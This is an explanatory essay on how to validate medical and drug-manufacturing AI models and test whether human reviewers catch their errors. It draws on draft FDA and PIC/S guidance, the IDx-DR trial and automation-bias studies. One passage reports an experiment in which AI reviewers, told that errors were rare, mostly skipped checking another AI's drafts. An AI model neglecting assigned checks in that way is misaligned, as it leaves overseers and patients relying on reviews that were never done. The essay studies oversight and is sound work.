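Repetition affects which cases a test needs as well as how many. The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Testing on 20 X-rays of patients with the implant would expose the fault immediately, but testing on 375 X-rays from a hospital that never treats such patients would not reveal it, however well the model scored.

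A fair objection to this premise is that a developer can fix a repeated fault everywhere it occurs, whereas no single update can correct the errors of 50 tired radiologists. Repetition does lasting harm only while the fault remains unknown, so this premise depends heavily on the other one, that unreviewed errors may stay unnoticed.

The chance that someone will notice an error varies with the use. If the model in the Drug A trial wrongly sends someone home and the life-threatening reaction follows, the investigators will probably hear about it. A slightly underfilled vial may never be noticed, and a missed tumour may be found a year later with no obvious link to the X-ray report. The FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk-management tools also account for how easily people can detect a harm, but its own matrix does not include this.

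A lack of complaints can therefore be mistaken for a lack of errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A hospital that has sent out 20,000 unreviewed reports without a complaint can't use 20,000 as the sample size in the rule of three, because nobody checked those reports. If radiologists re-read a random 375 and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.8%, provided they would have noticed every error. If they would have noticed only 60% of errors, the 375 reports count as 225 and the bound rises to about 1.3%.

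Human review doesn't remove this problem either. When review is mandatory, any error the reviewer doesn't correct carries a professional's approval, which may discourage anyone from looking again.

### Failures that no test contained

Defenders of review can argue that it is still useful where the model is more accurate than the person, because a test can only measure failures that occur in it. Suppose one case in 5,000, such as a child's X-ray sent to software meant for adults, is so unusual that the model's answer is absurd. A test of 2,430 cases has about a 60% chance of containing no such case. Showing that these failures affect fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases.

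A person might spot the child's X-ray immediately. The value of d is an average over all of a model's errors, and the rate could be 10% for subtle mistakes and close to 100% for absurd ones. The formula also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who orders 20 unnecessary repeat scans and prevents two deaths raises the error rate, even though most hospitals would want to keep that reviewer.

The FDA is considering another way to deal with failures that testing can't cover. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that exhaustive testing may be impractical for devices that use generative AI. The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards, including by having clinicians review a sample of its outputs. Sampling works well for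 faults that recur, but it would probably miss a failure that happens once in 5,000 cases.

The defenders' reply assumes that the reviewer is still paying attention when the unusual case arrives. Even a diligent reviewer may not be, because checking takes time and finds errors less often as the model becomes more accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers assigned to check another AI's drafts. Given the stated costs of a check and of a missed error, checking a whole draft was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the error rate was 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing.

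People face the same trade-off, though the experiment provides no direct evidence about them. If d falls as m falls, a better model can lead to worse final decisions. Suppose an update halves m from 2% to 1%, and reviewers who come to trust the model let d slip from 60% to 10%. The final error rate rises from 0.8% to 0.9%. A hospital that keeps its reviewers mainly to catch the one absurd output in 5,000 would need to know how they perform after thousands of correct outputs, which its ordinary test of the model can't measure.

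## What must be shown for a model that decides alone

When a model has no human reviewers, the main evidence available before release comes from testing the model by itself. Such testing can't show how attentive reviewers are, which matters only for models that have them. The FDA and PIC/S drafts describe much the same procedure, in which the company states what the model is for, sets the level of performance it must reach, and tests the finished model on cases that were not used to develop it. Most of the detail in the drafts guards against the many ways a poor model can get a good score.

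Annex 22 may still change. *Final Minutes* (2026), the record of a June meeting between the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators, gives early 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to consultant Sachin Bhandari's November 2026 guest column in Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The exclusion of generative AI from critical uses might be revised, since EMA noted when announcing its summer workshop that the consultation suggested support for allowing such models.

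### The stated use and the pass mark

A test score applies only to the kinds of cases tested, so the description of the model's intended use comes first. PIC/S wants this description to cover the task in detail and the data the model will receive, including all common and rare variations and any inputs that might be faulty or biased. An expert in the process takes responsibility for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing begins.

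A camera system that accepts or rejects vials of Drug B, the injectable in the FDA's example, may inspect vials from two filling lines, in clear or amber glass. Some will still have foam on the liquid's surface at inspection. If nobody lists foam as a variation, the test will probably include no foamy vials, and a model that mistakes foam for liquid will pass. The list also supplies the subgroups for later scoring, which PIC/S suggests defining by features such as site, equipment, material, or the type and severity of a defect.

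Listing the inputs is much harder for a model that accepts free text. Mintz reports that for generative AI devices the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. A developer would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and the ability to generalize, then confirm the results in real or representative clinical conditions. The developer would test a sample of tasks, as a medical exam does, instead of giving a full account of the inputs. The analogy may overestimate the model, because a doctor who passes an exam can probably do many related things that the exam left out, and there is less reason to assume that of software.

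The company also has to choose its measures and acceptance criteria, and a poor choice of either can hide a bad model. If one vial in 100 is underfilled, a model that accepts every vial is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. A company that sees the results before choosing its criteria can set them to fit whatever the model scored. PIC/S therefore asks for approval of the criteria before testing starts. The criteria may differ between subgroups, so a company could set a stricter criterion for half-empty vials than for vials that are 2% short.

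### As good as the process it replaces

PIC/S requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well that process performs. Many factories may know how many vials their inspectors reject but not how many defective ones they miss. Pharmaceutical Online's columnist reads the rule as requiring companies to measure how well the people who do the job today perform.

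To measure its inspectors' sensitivity, a company could mix 100 known underfilled vials into a normal day's production. If the inspectors catch 80, their measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. A model with a true sensitivity of 82% might therefore be better or worse than the inspectors. PIC/S doesn't say how to treat this uncertainty. A cautious company would use more vials or require the model's sensitivity to exceed the top of the interval. It would also give the inspectors and the model the same vials so that neither got an easier set.

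The rule protects only what the company measures. An inspector who checks fill levels may also notice a cracked stopper or a fibre in the liquid. A model that looks only at the level could meet every criterion while the factory stops catching cracks and fibres. To apply the rule properly, the company would have to find out what its inspectors catch in practice, which may be more than their job description lists.

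### Test cases and correct answers

Test cases can resemble the training cases too closely even when no image appears in both sets. If a company photographs the same vial twice and puts one picture in each set, the model may recognise a scratch on the glass. PIC/S therefore wants companies to keep objects used in training out of the final test, unless the features in question are independent. The FDA gives examples of wider separation, such as test data from a different clinical trial, health system or production batch.

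Repeated testing can let an unacceptable model pass by luck. If a company tests ten unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. PIC/S asks companies to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times, so that an inspector can take the number of attempts into account when judging a pass. If a firm is too small to keep its staff apart, PIC/S allows someone who might have seen the test data to train the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

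An independent test set can still be too easy. Suppose a company discards 50 blurred pictures out of 1,000, and the model gets 940 of the other 950 right. The company can report 98.9% accuracy, but accuracy could be as low as 94% on the production line, where blurred pictures still occur. PIC/S wants companies to fully justify every exclusion, specify any image processing, such as cropping, in advance, and explain why that processing matches real conditions. It advises against using generative AI to make test data or labels, presumably because generated pictures may lack the unusual faults found in real ones.

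Every score also depends on the reference standard. PIC/S asks for a "very high degree of correctness", which a company might reach through several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The FDA wants a summary of how well the reference method itself performs. Errors in the reference can lower or raise a score. If the reference is wrong about 2% of vials, a perfect model scores 98%. But if the same inspectors labelled both the training vials and the test vials, the model may have learned their mistakes, which would then be scored as correct answers. Weighing the vials avoids both problems, but few medical questions can be checked with a comparable measurement.

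A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the factory photographed all its underfilled vials on one afternoon, against a darker background. The model may learn to reject dark backgrounds and still do well on test pictures from the same afternoon. PIC/S asks companies to record which features of the test data contributed to each classification, using a heat map where applicable, and to review those features before approving the results. A heat map that highlights the background instead of the liquid would reveal the fault.

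### Subgroups and missing answers

Suppose the vial model catches 950 of 1,000 underfilled vials. On the main line it catches 873 of 900, or 97%, but on an older line it catches only 77 of 100. The overall rate of 95% is accurate, but it hides how much less protection patients have when their vials come from the older line. Scoring each subgroup separately reveals the difference, provided that each has enough cases. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, so that readers can see how precise the estimate is. It also suggests repeatability studies, which could check whether the model gives the same answer for two pictures of the same vial.

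Leaving cases unanswered can also inflate a model's score. If a model declines 200 of 1,000 cases and gets 784 of the other 800 right, it is 98% accurate on the cases it answered but has settled only 78% of all cases correctly. The company should decide before the test how to count the 200 declined cases, and the fair way depends on what will happen to such cases in use. A discarded vial costs a little money, but a patient who goes home without a result may have the disease.

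PIC/S wants the metrics, the criteria and a script of every step in an approved test plan. If the model fails, or the company leaves out some of the test data, the company has to document, investigate and justify it. The FDA also asks for a report that describes any departures from the plan. Without these records, an outsider couldn't tell a test that went as planned from one the company adjusted until the model passed.

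### After release

A model that passed its test can perform worse later even if no one changes it, for example because a lamp above the filling line fades or a new supplier's glass reflects more light. The FDA uses the term *life cycle maintenance* for the planned activities that keep a model fit for its context of use as conditions change.

PIC/S asks for regular monitoring of both performance and inputs. Performance monitoring compares outputs with correct answers, which a factory without reviewers has to collect separately. It could weigh 50 vials a shift, but if 1% are underfilled, it would need about 200 shifts to find 100 underfilled vials. Input monitoring doesn't need correct answers. When the lamp fades, the average brightness of the pictures falls, which can trigger an alarm the same day. The alarm shows only that conditions have changed, so someone still has to check whether the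 model's accuracy has changed too.

Deliberate changes need *change control*, a procedure in which the company documents each change and decides whether to retest the model. PIC/S extends this to the physical objects the model inspects, so the new glass would count, and the company needs to fully justify any decision not to retest. Separate controls should detect unauthorised changes to the software. In drug manufacturing, the FDA wants plans that state the performance metrics, how often the company will check them and what will trigger a retest. If a change affects performance, the company may have to retrain and retest the model and report to the agency, although companies can propose in advance which changes they may make without a submission.

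The two drafts differ on models that keep learning after release. The FDA tells companies to anticipate and evaluate changes the model makes to itself. PIC/S would bar such models from critical uses in medicine factories. PIC/S's position is easier to defend for a model that decides alone, because a test of an earlier version is weak evidence about a model that has changed since.

### IDx-DR in its pivotal trial

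Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can prevent blindness. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the evidence, in enough detail to check it against the steps above. IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial.

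The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary-care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the researchers excluded people who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, which matters because the practices that would buy the system have the same kind of staff. If the software rejected the pictures after three attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times.

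The reference standard was based on much better images than the software received. Certified photographers used a second camera to take three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with scans of its thickness. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where experts graded the same flat images the software analyzed. The trial version reached 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

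Before the trial began, IDx locked the software and its threshold. An outside firm held the system and the results and denied IDx access to both until the data were final.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level to rule out statistically | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target discussed with the FDA | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

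The trial passed, and it shows with reasonable confidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. The observed sensitivity of 87.2% exceeds the 85% target, as the published abstract emphasises, but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so a true sensitivity of 83% would fit the data. The trial included 198 people with the disease. With the same observed sensitivity, it would have needed roughly 900 to 1,000, depending on how the researchers calculated the interval, to put the whole interval above 85%. Specificity cleared its target without this ambiguity.

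About half of those 198 were recruited because they had poorly controlled blood sugar, a planned change during the trial to find enough people with the disease. The researchers corrected the specificity for this selection. Among the 500 people in the main analysis who joined without it, 97 had more than mild disease. At that rate, the system would correctly refer about 169 of 1,000 such patients, miss 25 and send 75 to a specialist unnecessarily. Most of the misses would probably be moderate cases, because the system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

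Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, 73 are missing from the main result. Forty had incomplete reference grading. The software rejected the other 33 people's images as inadequate even after repeat attempts, and 10 of those 33 had the disease.

| How to count people with missing results | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% (173 of 198) |
| Add the ten unreadable cases as misses | 83.2% (173 of 208) |
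| Add the ten unreadable cases as successful referrals | 88.0% (183 of 208) |
| Assume the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade | 80.7% |

The first figure is the simple proportion, which differs slightly from the trial's modelled 87.2%. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the last figure themselves, and it would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. The middle rows differ only in what the practice does with patients whose pictures are unreadable. These patients lose little if the practice sends them all to an eye specialist, but if it sends them home, the system's effective sensitivity falls by about four percentage points. They aren't a random group, since nearly half of the 73 had clouded lenses, or lenses that the readers couldn't grade, compared with one in ten of the other patients.

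The researchers found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but only 12 people in the main analysis were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had it, too few to detect even a large difference in sensitivity.

It is harder to say whether the system is as good as what it replaces. Earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists against the same standard. The trial did not test ophthalmologists, so the comparison is between results from different patients. If the true baseline were 33%, a system that missed six cases in ten would satisfy a rule that it do no worse, which is a good reason to set an absolute threshold as well. On the other hand, fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many of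 them the system does not replace an examination.

### IDx-DR in practice

Results from routine care are harder to interpret. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, reports a study of a later version of the software in a Dutch diabetes care programme, with three retinal specialists as the reference. Sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another, while specificity was 84% and 86%. The two schemes probably set different thresholds for disease that needs referral, so a patient whom the software cleared could count as correctly cleared under one and as a missed case under the other. A hospital can learn little from the 91% figure unless it knows which threshold its own specialists use.

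The review also gives a negative predictive value of 97% for the scheme with 68% sensitivity. This is the share of people given an all-clear who don't have the disease, and it is high mainly because most people tested don't have it. If 80 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with those figures misses 26 of them and correctly clears 791 others, so about 97% of its all-clears are right. If a company used this measure as its acceptance criterion, a system that misses about a third of cases could pass.

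For disease that threatens sight, the Dutch study found a sensitivity of only 62% to 64%, against 97% in the American trial. The gap may be partly due to how each study counted correct results. The American trial counted any positive result for someone with severe disease as correct. The European version of the system sorts patients into four grades. If the Dutch researchers accepted only the top grade as correct, they would have counted a severe case graded as moderate as a miss, even though the patient would still see a specialist.

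Hospitals have also begun to use the system on different patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study, examined inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, whereas the American trial recruited people without symptoms from primary care. Under the FDA's approach to drug models, this would be a new context of use, and the 2018 figures alone would not be enough to show how well the system works there.

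The 2025 review also describes a more encouraging evaluation of NaIA-RD, a Spanish tool for general practitioners, in more than 42,000 patients. When the tool worked autonomously, it cut clinicians' workload by a factor of more than four and missed no case of sight-threatening disease. The absence of misses is more reassuring if there were many such cases. By the rule of three, no misses in 30 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 10%, and no misses in 300 with a rate of up to 1%.

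### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

IDx-DR has one narrow task. Software that reports a chest X-ray as normal has a much broader one, because a radiologist's "normal" covers the lungs, the heart, the bones and whatever else is in view. The reference standard for that software therefore has to cover all of them.

The evidence on sensitivity looks strong. Sensitivity was above 99% in the studies that Nash and colleagues cite in their proposal for British hospitals, though the developers accepted many false alarms in exchange. IDx-DR's developers couldn't accept false alarms as freely, since each one sends a patient to another appointment.

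A hospital should still ask what the 99% was measured against. If radiologists supply the correct answers by reading the same X-rays, a patient whose tumour nobody can see on the X-ray counts as normal. The 2022 cohort study that used CT scans as its reference found an average sensitivity of only 88.5%. The system in that study also raised fewer false alarms, so a less cautious threshold may explain much of the difference, and the reference standard could explain some of it.

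Confirming such a figure locally takes a large test. To show that the software misses at most 1% of abnormal X-rays, allowing for up to 12 misses in the test, a hospital would need about 1,945 abnormal images. If one X-ray in ten is abnormal, it would need about 19,450 X-rays, each with a verified answer. Few hospitals could manage this alone, so a national programme or a group of hospitals seems more realistic. Even then, the test would measure the software's accuracy but not what happens to patients whose doctors receive a normal report that no radiologist has read.

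### Rare conditions, other diseases and new sites

Even a large test contains few cases of any rare condition. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people in its trial who had proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as about 17%. The same problem affects chest X-rays. If 2% of the 1,945 abnormal images show a collapsed lung, the test contains 39 such images, and a model that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%. A hospital could collect extra cases of the most dangerous conditions, as the IDx-DR researchers did for retinopathy in general, but only for conditions it has thought of.

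Some patients have a different disease from the one the model looks for. In the IDx-DR trial, the expert readers noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software flagged five of them for retinopathy and cleared the other six, about two of whom would be expected to have glaucoma. It also cleared 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues stress that these are only observations, because they didn't design the trial to measure accuracy on other eye diseases.

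These aren't errors by the system's own standard, since it correctly reported no more than mild retinopathy. They do no harm to a patient who would never have seen an ophthalmologist anyway, but one who cancels a full eye examination because the system found no problem may lose the chance of early treatment. A practice can reduce that risk by stating in the result that it covers only one disease, which it names, and that other eye checks are still necessary.

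A company can overlook the foreseeable problem of using a model at a new site. Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of incidents in its factories. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site. There it never rated an incident above medium, even when the rating should have been high, because the reports lacked words such as "sterile" that it had learned to associate with danger. The quality team approved every rating, and the fault came to light only when Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site. A test that treated the packaging site as a subgroup would probably have caught it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site outside its training data.

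## Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes, and how to test it

The quality team at the packaging site could have rejected any of the tool's ratings, but it approved all of them, including those that were too low. Nobody had measured how often the team caught the tool's mistakes. To find out, a company has to show its reviewers outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they correct. Researchers have run such experiments mainly with radiologists and, more recently, with physicians who consult language models. The results vary a lot by task and reviewer, but they are poor enough that no company should assume its own staff have a high catch rate.

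### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

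| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate final error rate on the 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column combines the other two, given that 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. The very experienced radiologists did about as well, and the others did worse.

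These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, praises the design but, because the AI was simulated, treats the result as a measure of how people respond to supposed AI advice. The scoring was also strict. A radiologist who chose the category next to the correct one was marked wrong, even if the patient would have had the same biopsy. Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

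A study published in July 2026 made that comparison using a commercial AI tool and its real mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Inexperience doesn't explain the drop, since the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same group.

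The first percentage is how often these readers find such cancers when they work alone. The second is the share they found with the AI's output in view, as reviewers would have it in practice, so it is the right estimate of *d*, the share of the model's errors that a reviewer corrects. A company that used the first percentage instead would overstate the number of cancers its reviewers catch by about 32 for every 100 the AI misses.

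Oddly, readers in the study also did better with wrong prompts than with none. On 14 normal mammograms where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. They may have dismissed prompts with low scores, since the tool displayed any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. Or they may have called back fewer women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The unaided reading always came first, so the order might matter. Looking at the cancers that the AI did mark would help separate the two explanations. If readers found fewer of those as well, missing prompts can't fully explain the drop in sensitivity.

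Chen's team used cameras to track the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for less time. The differences are small but consistent with readers looking less carefully at images the AI hadn't marked.

Experience may help more against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss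 it, but has no such spot to check when the AI misses something, which may be why 14 years of practice helped the readers in the Nottingham study so little.

### Physicians who consult language models

A language model's mistake might be harder to spot when it is part of a fluent argument. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a randomised trial to measure how physicians respond to such mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

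Random assignment rules out the possibility that one group had harder cases, and the result suggests that 20 hours of training isn't enough protection. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help that right ones would have given. To separate the two effects, a trial needs a third group that works without any AI.

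*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study with such a baseline. The 223 healthcare professionals in the study were much more likely to decide correctly when the AI was right, and their accuracy fell significantly below the baseline when it was wrong. Some of the harm from wrong AI output is therefore a real drop in accuracy, and not only a missed benefit.

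Training may still be useful for other reasons. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that language models seem to help physicians more when paired with AI-literacy training or a collaborative workflow. Both findings can be true, because learning to make better use of good advice doesn't necessarily teach a physician to recognise bad advice.

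There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers used a classifier to try to tell, from physicians' notes alone, which physicians had worked with the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's content. However, physicians who never read the chatbot's material would also have written ordinary notes, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors anyone caught.

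### Where people and AI do better together

These experiments focus on wrong outputs, but the overall result also matters to a hospital. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

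On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say, as in a mandatory human check.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments on different tasks that kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

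| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 birds, the AI alone made 27 errors and a person working with the AI made ten, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors, or 63%. For every 100 hotel reviews, a person working with the AI made 31 errors, four more than the AI alone, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

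If so, review works best where the model is weaker than the reviewer, and companies have the least reason to buy such a model. The experiments are old by AI standards, and many participants were students or online workers. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on any particular model, and more tasks would fall in the hotel-review group as models get stronger.

A 2025 mammography study suggests the opposite. RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published it, announced that AI had made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. Sensitivity was 81.7% without the AI and 87.2% with it, which the researchers regarded as comparable, and reading took about 30 seconds either way.

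This study and the Nottingham one can both be right. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. Without it, radiologists find 72 of the 90 and seven of the ten, 79 in total. With it, they find 81 of the 90 but only four of the ten, 85 in total. (The figures for the 90 are invented; those for the ten follow the Nottingham result.) The AI raises the total by six, although automation bias makes radiologists miss three more of the cancers it didn't mark. The difference between the two studies is probably the share of cases in which the AI was wrong, which was 28 out of 60 in Nottingham.

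A company can therefore report truthfully that its readers do better with the model without knowing whether they catch its errors. The overall result may be enough for an assisted reading tool, but not when the company has tested its model less because a reviewer is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### Time pressure, rare errors and lost skill

Reviewers often work under worse conditions than those in an experiment. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their overall performance, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the effect more severe. This is only one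 experiment, and hurried reviewers may also skip checks in ways that a laboratory task doesn't capture.

The rarity of mistakes probably matters more. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known answers into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. The study involved no AI, and the radiologists were looking for cancers rather than a model's mistakes, but a reviewer whose model is wrong in 2% of cases is also looking for something rare. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so reviewers in ordinary use could catch a smaller share of mistakes than even those results imply.

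Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch a model's mistakes. The evidence cited most often comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

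If the AI caused the drop, doctors who had come to rely on it missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed between them. In the second period, examinations done with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the earlier 28.4%. An AI that normally helps doctors find adenomas would not normally be expected to leave them finding fewer than before, so something besides lost skill may have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

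Even so, the possibility means a company needs to check whether reviewers can still do the task without the model. A reviewer who passed a test before the model arrived may not pass it two years later, and new staff may never have done the task unaided. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the Nottingham study, calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. A plan to fall back on manual work when the model fails also depends on this skill.

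### What a reviewer needs

To catch the model's mistakes, the investigator in the Drug A trial, whose screen shows only "low risk", would need at least the lab results and a chance to examine each participant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, so she also needs the evidence in a form she can use, which a link to a 300-page medical record is not.

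There is only weak evidence that giving the reviewer the model's explanation helps her catch its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, and the medical-education review says that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. Unlike a lab result, an explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake.

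The reviewer must also be able to judge what she sees. A company can test this by hiding the model's output and asking her to sort participants whose outcomes it already knows. If she does no better than guessing, she can't be expected to catch the model's errors, and the company doesn't need to run a more expensive test. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, as the Nottingham readers show.

Time is easy to calculate but often left out. If a reviewer has an hour before 20 participants are due to go home, she has three minutes for each, including the time it takes to open the record. Authority is harder to measure because the obstacles may be informal. She may have the right to overrule the model, but approval may take one click while keeping someone overnight takes a form, a call to the sponsor and an argument about beds.

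Where possible, the reviewer should record her own rating before the screen reveals the model's, so that at least one judgement is free of the model's influence. The company can then see which of her correct ratings she gave up after seeing the output, as Rosbach and colleagues could with their pathologists. However, this takes longer and loses some of the benefit of a tool that directs attention while a person is still looking. It may also make her cling to her first answer when the model is right, which could do more harm than automation bias if the model is much more accurate than she is.

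### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when it fails, blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the output.

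The earlier example of Drug A has this structure. The company adds an investigator, but the same four participants go home, and if one of them dies, she will have signed the discharge.

Review sometimes works. People corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, and the readers in Nottingham still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. But this doesn't answer the second half of the objection, because an imperfect check can do some good and still be an excuse for using a system that nobody should have adopted.

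Another reply is that the realistic alternative to a weak check may be no check. If a hospital with a large backlog couldn't install the software with radiologists checking it, it might install the same software without them. Green would presumably answer that this supports his point, because it assumes the hospital will adopt the software, and adoption is the decision that needs justifying.

The more promising reply is to accept most of Green's argument and supply the evidence he asks for. He would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to show that the algorithm is suitable and that any oversight they propose has empirical support, with public review before adoption. That support is easier to get in medicine and drug manufacturing than in many of the government decisions he discusses. A factory can weigh a vial and a hospital can compare an X-ray with a CT scan, but a judge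 can't find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. Manufacturers and hospitals can therefore measure reviewers' performance on known errors and include the result in the validation file.

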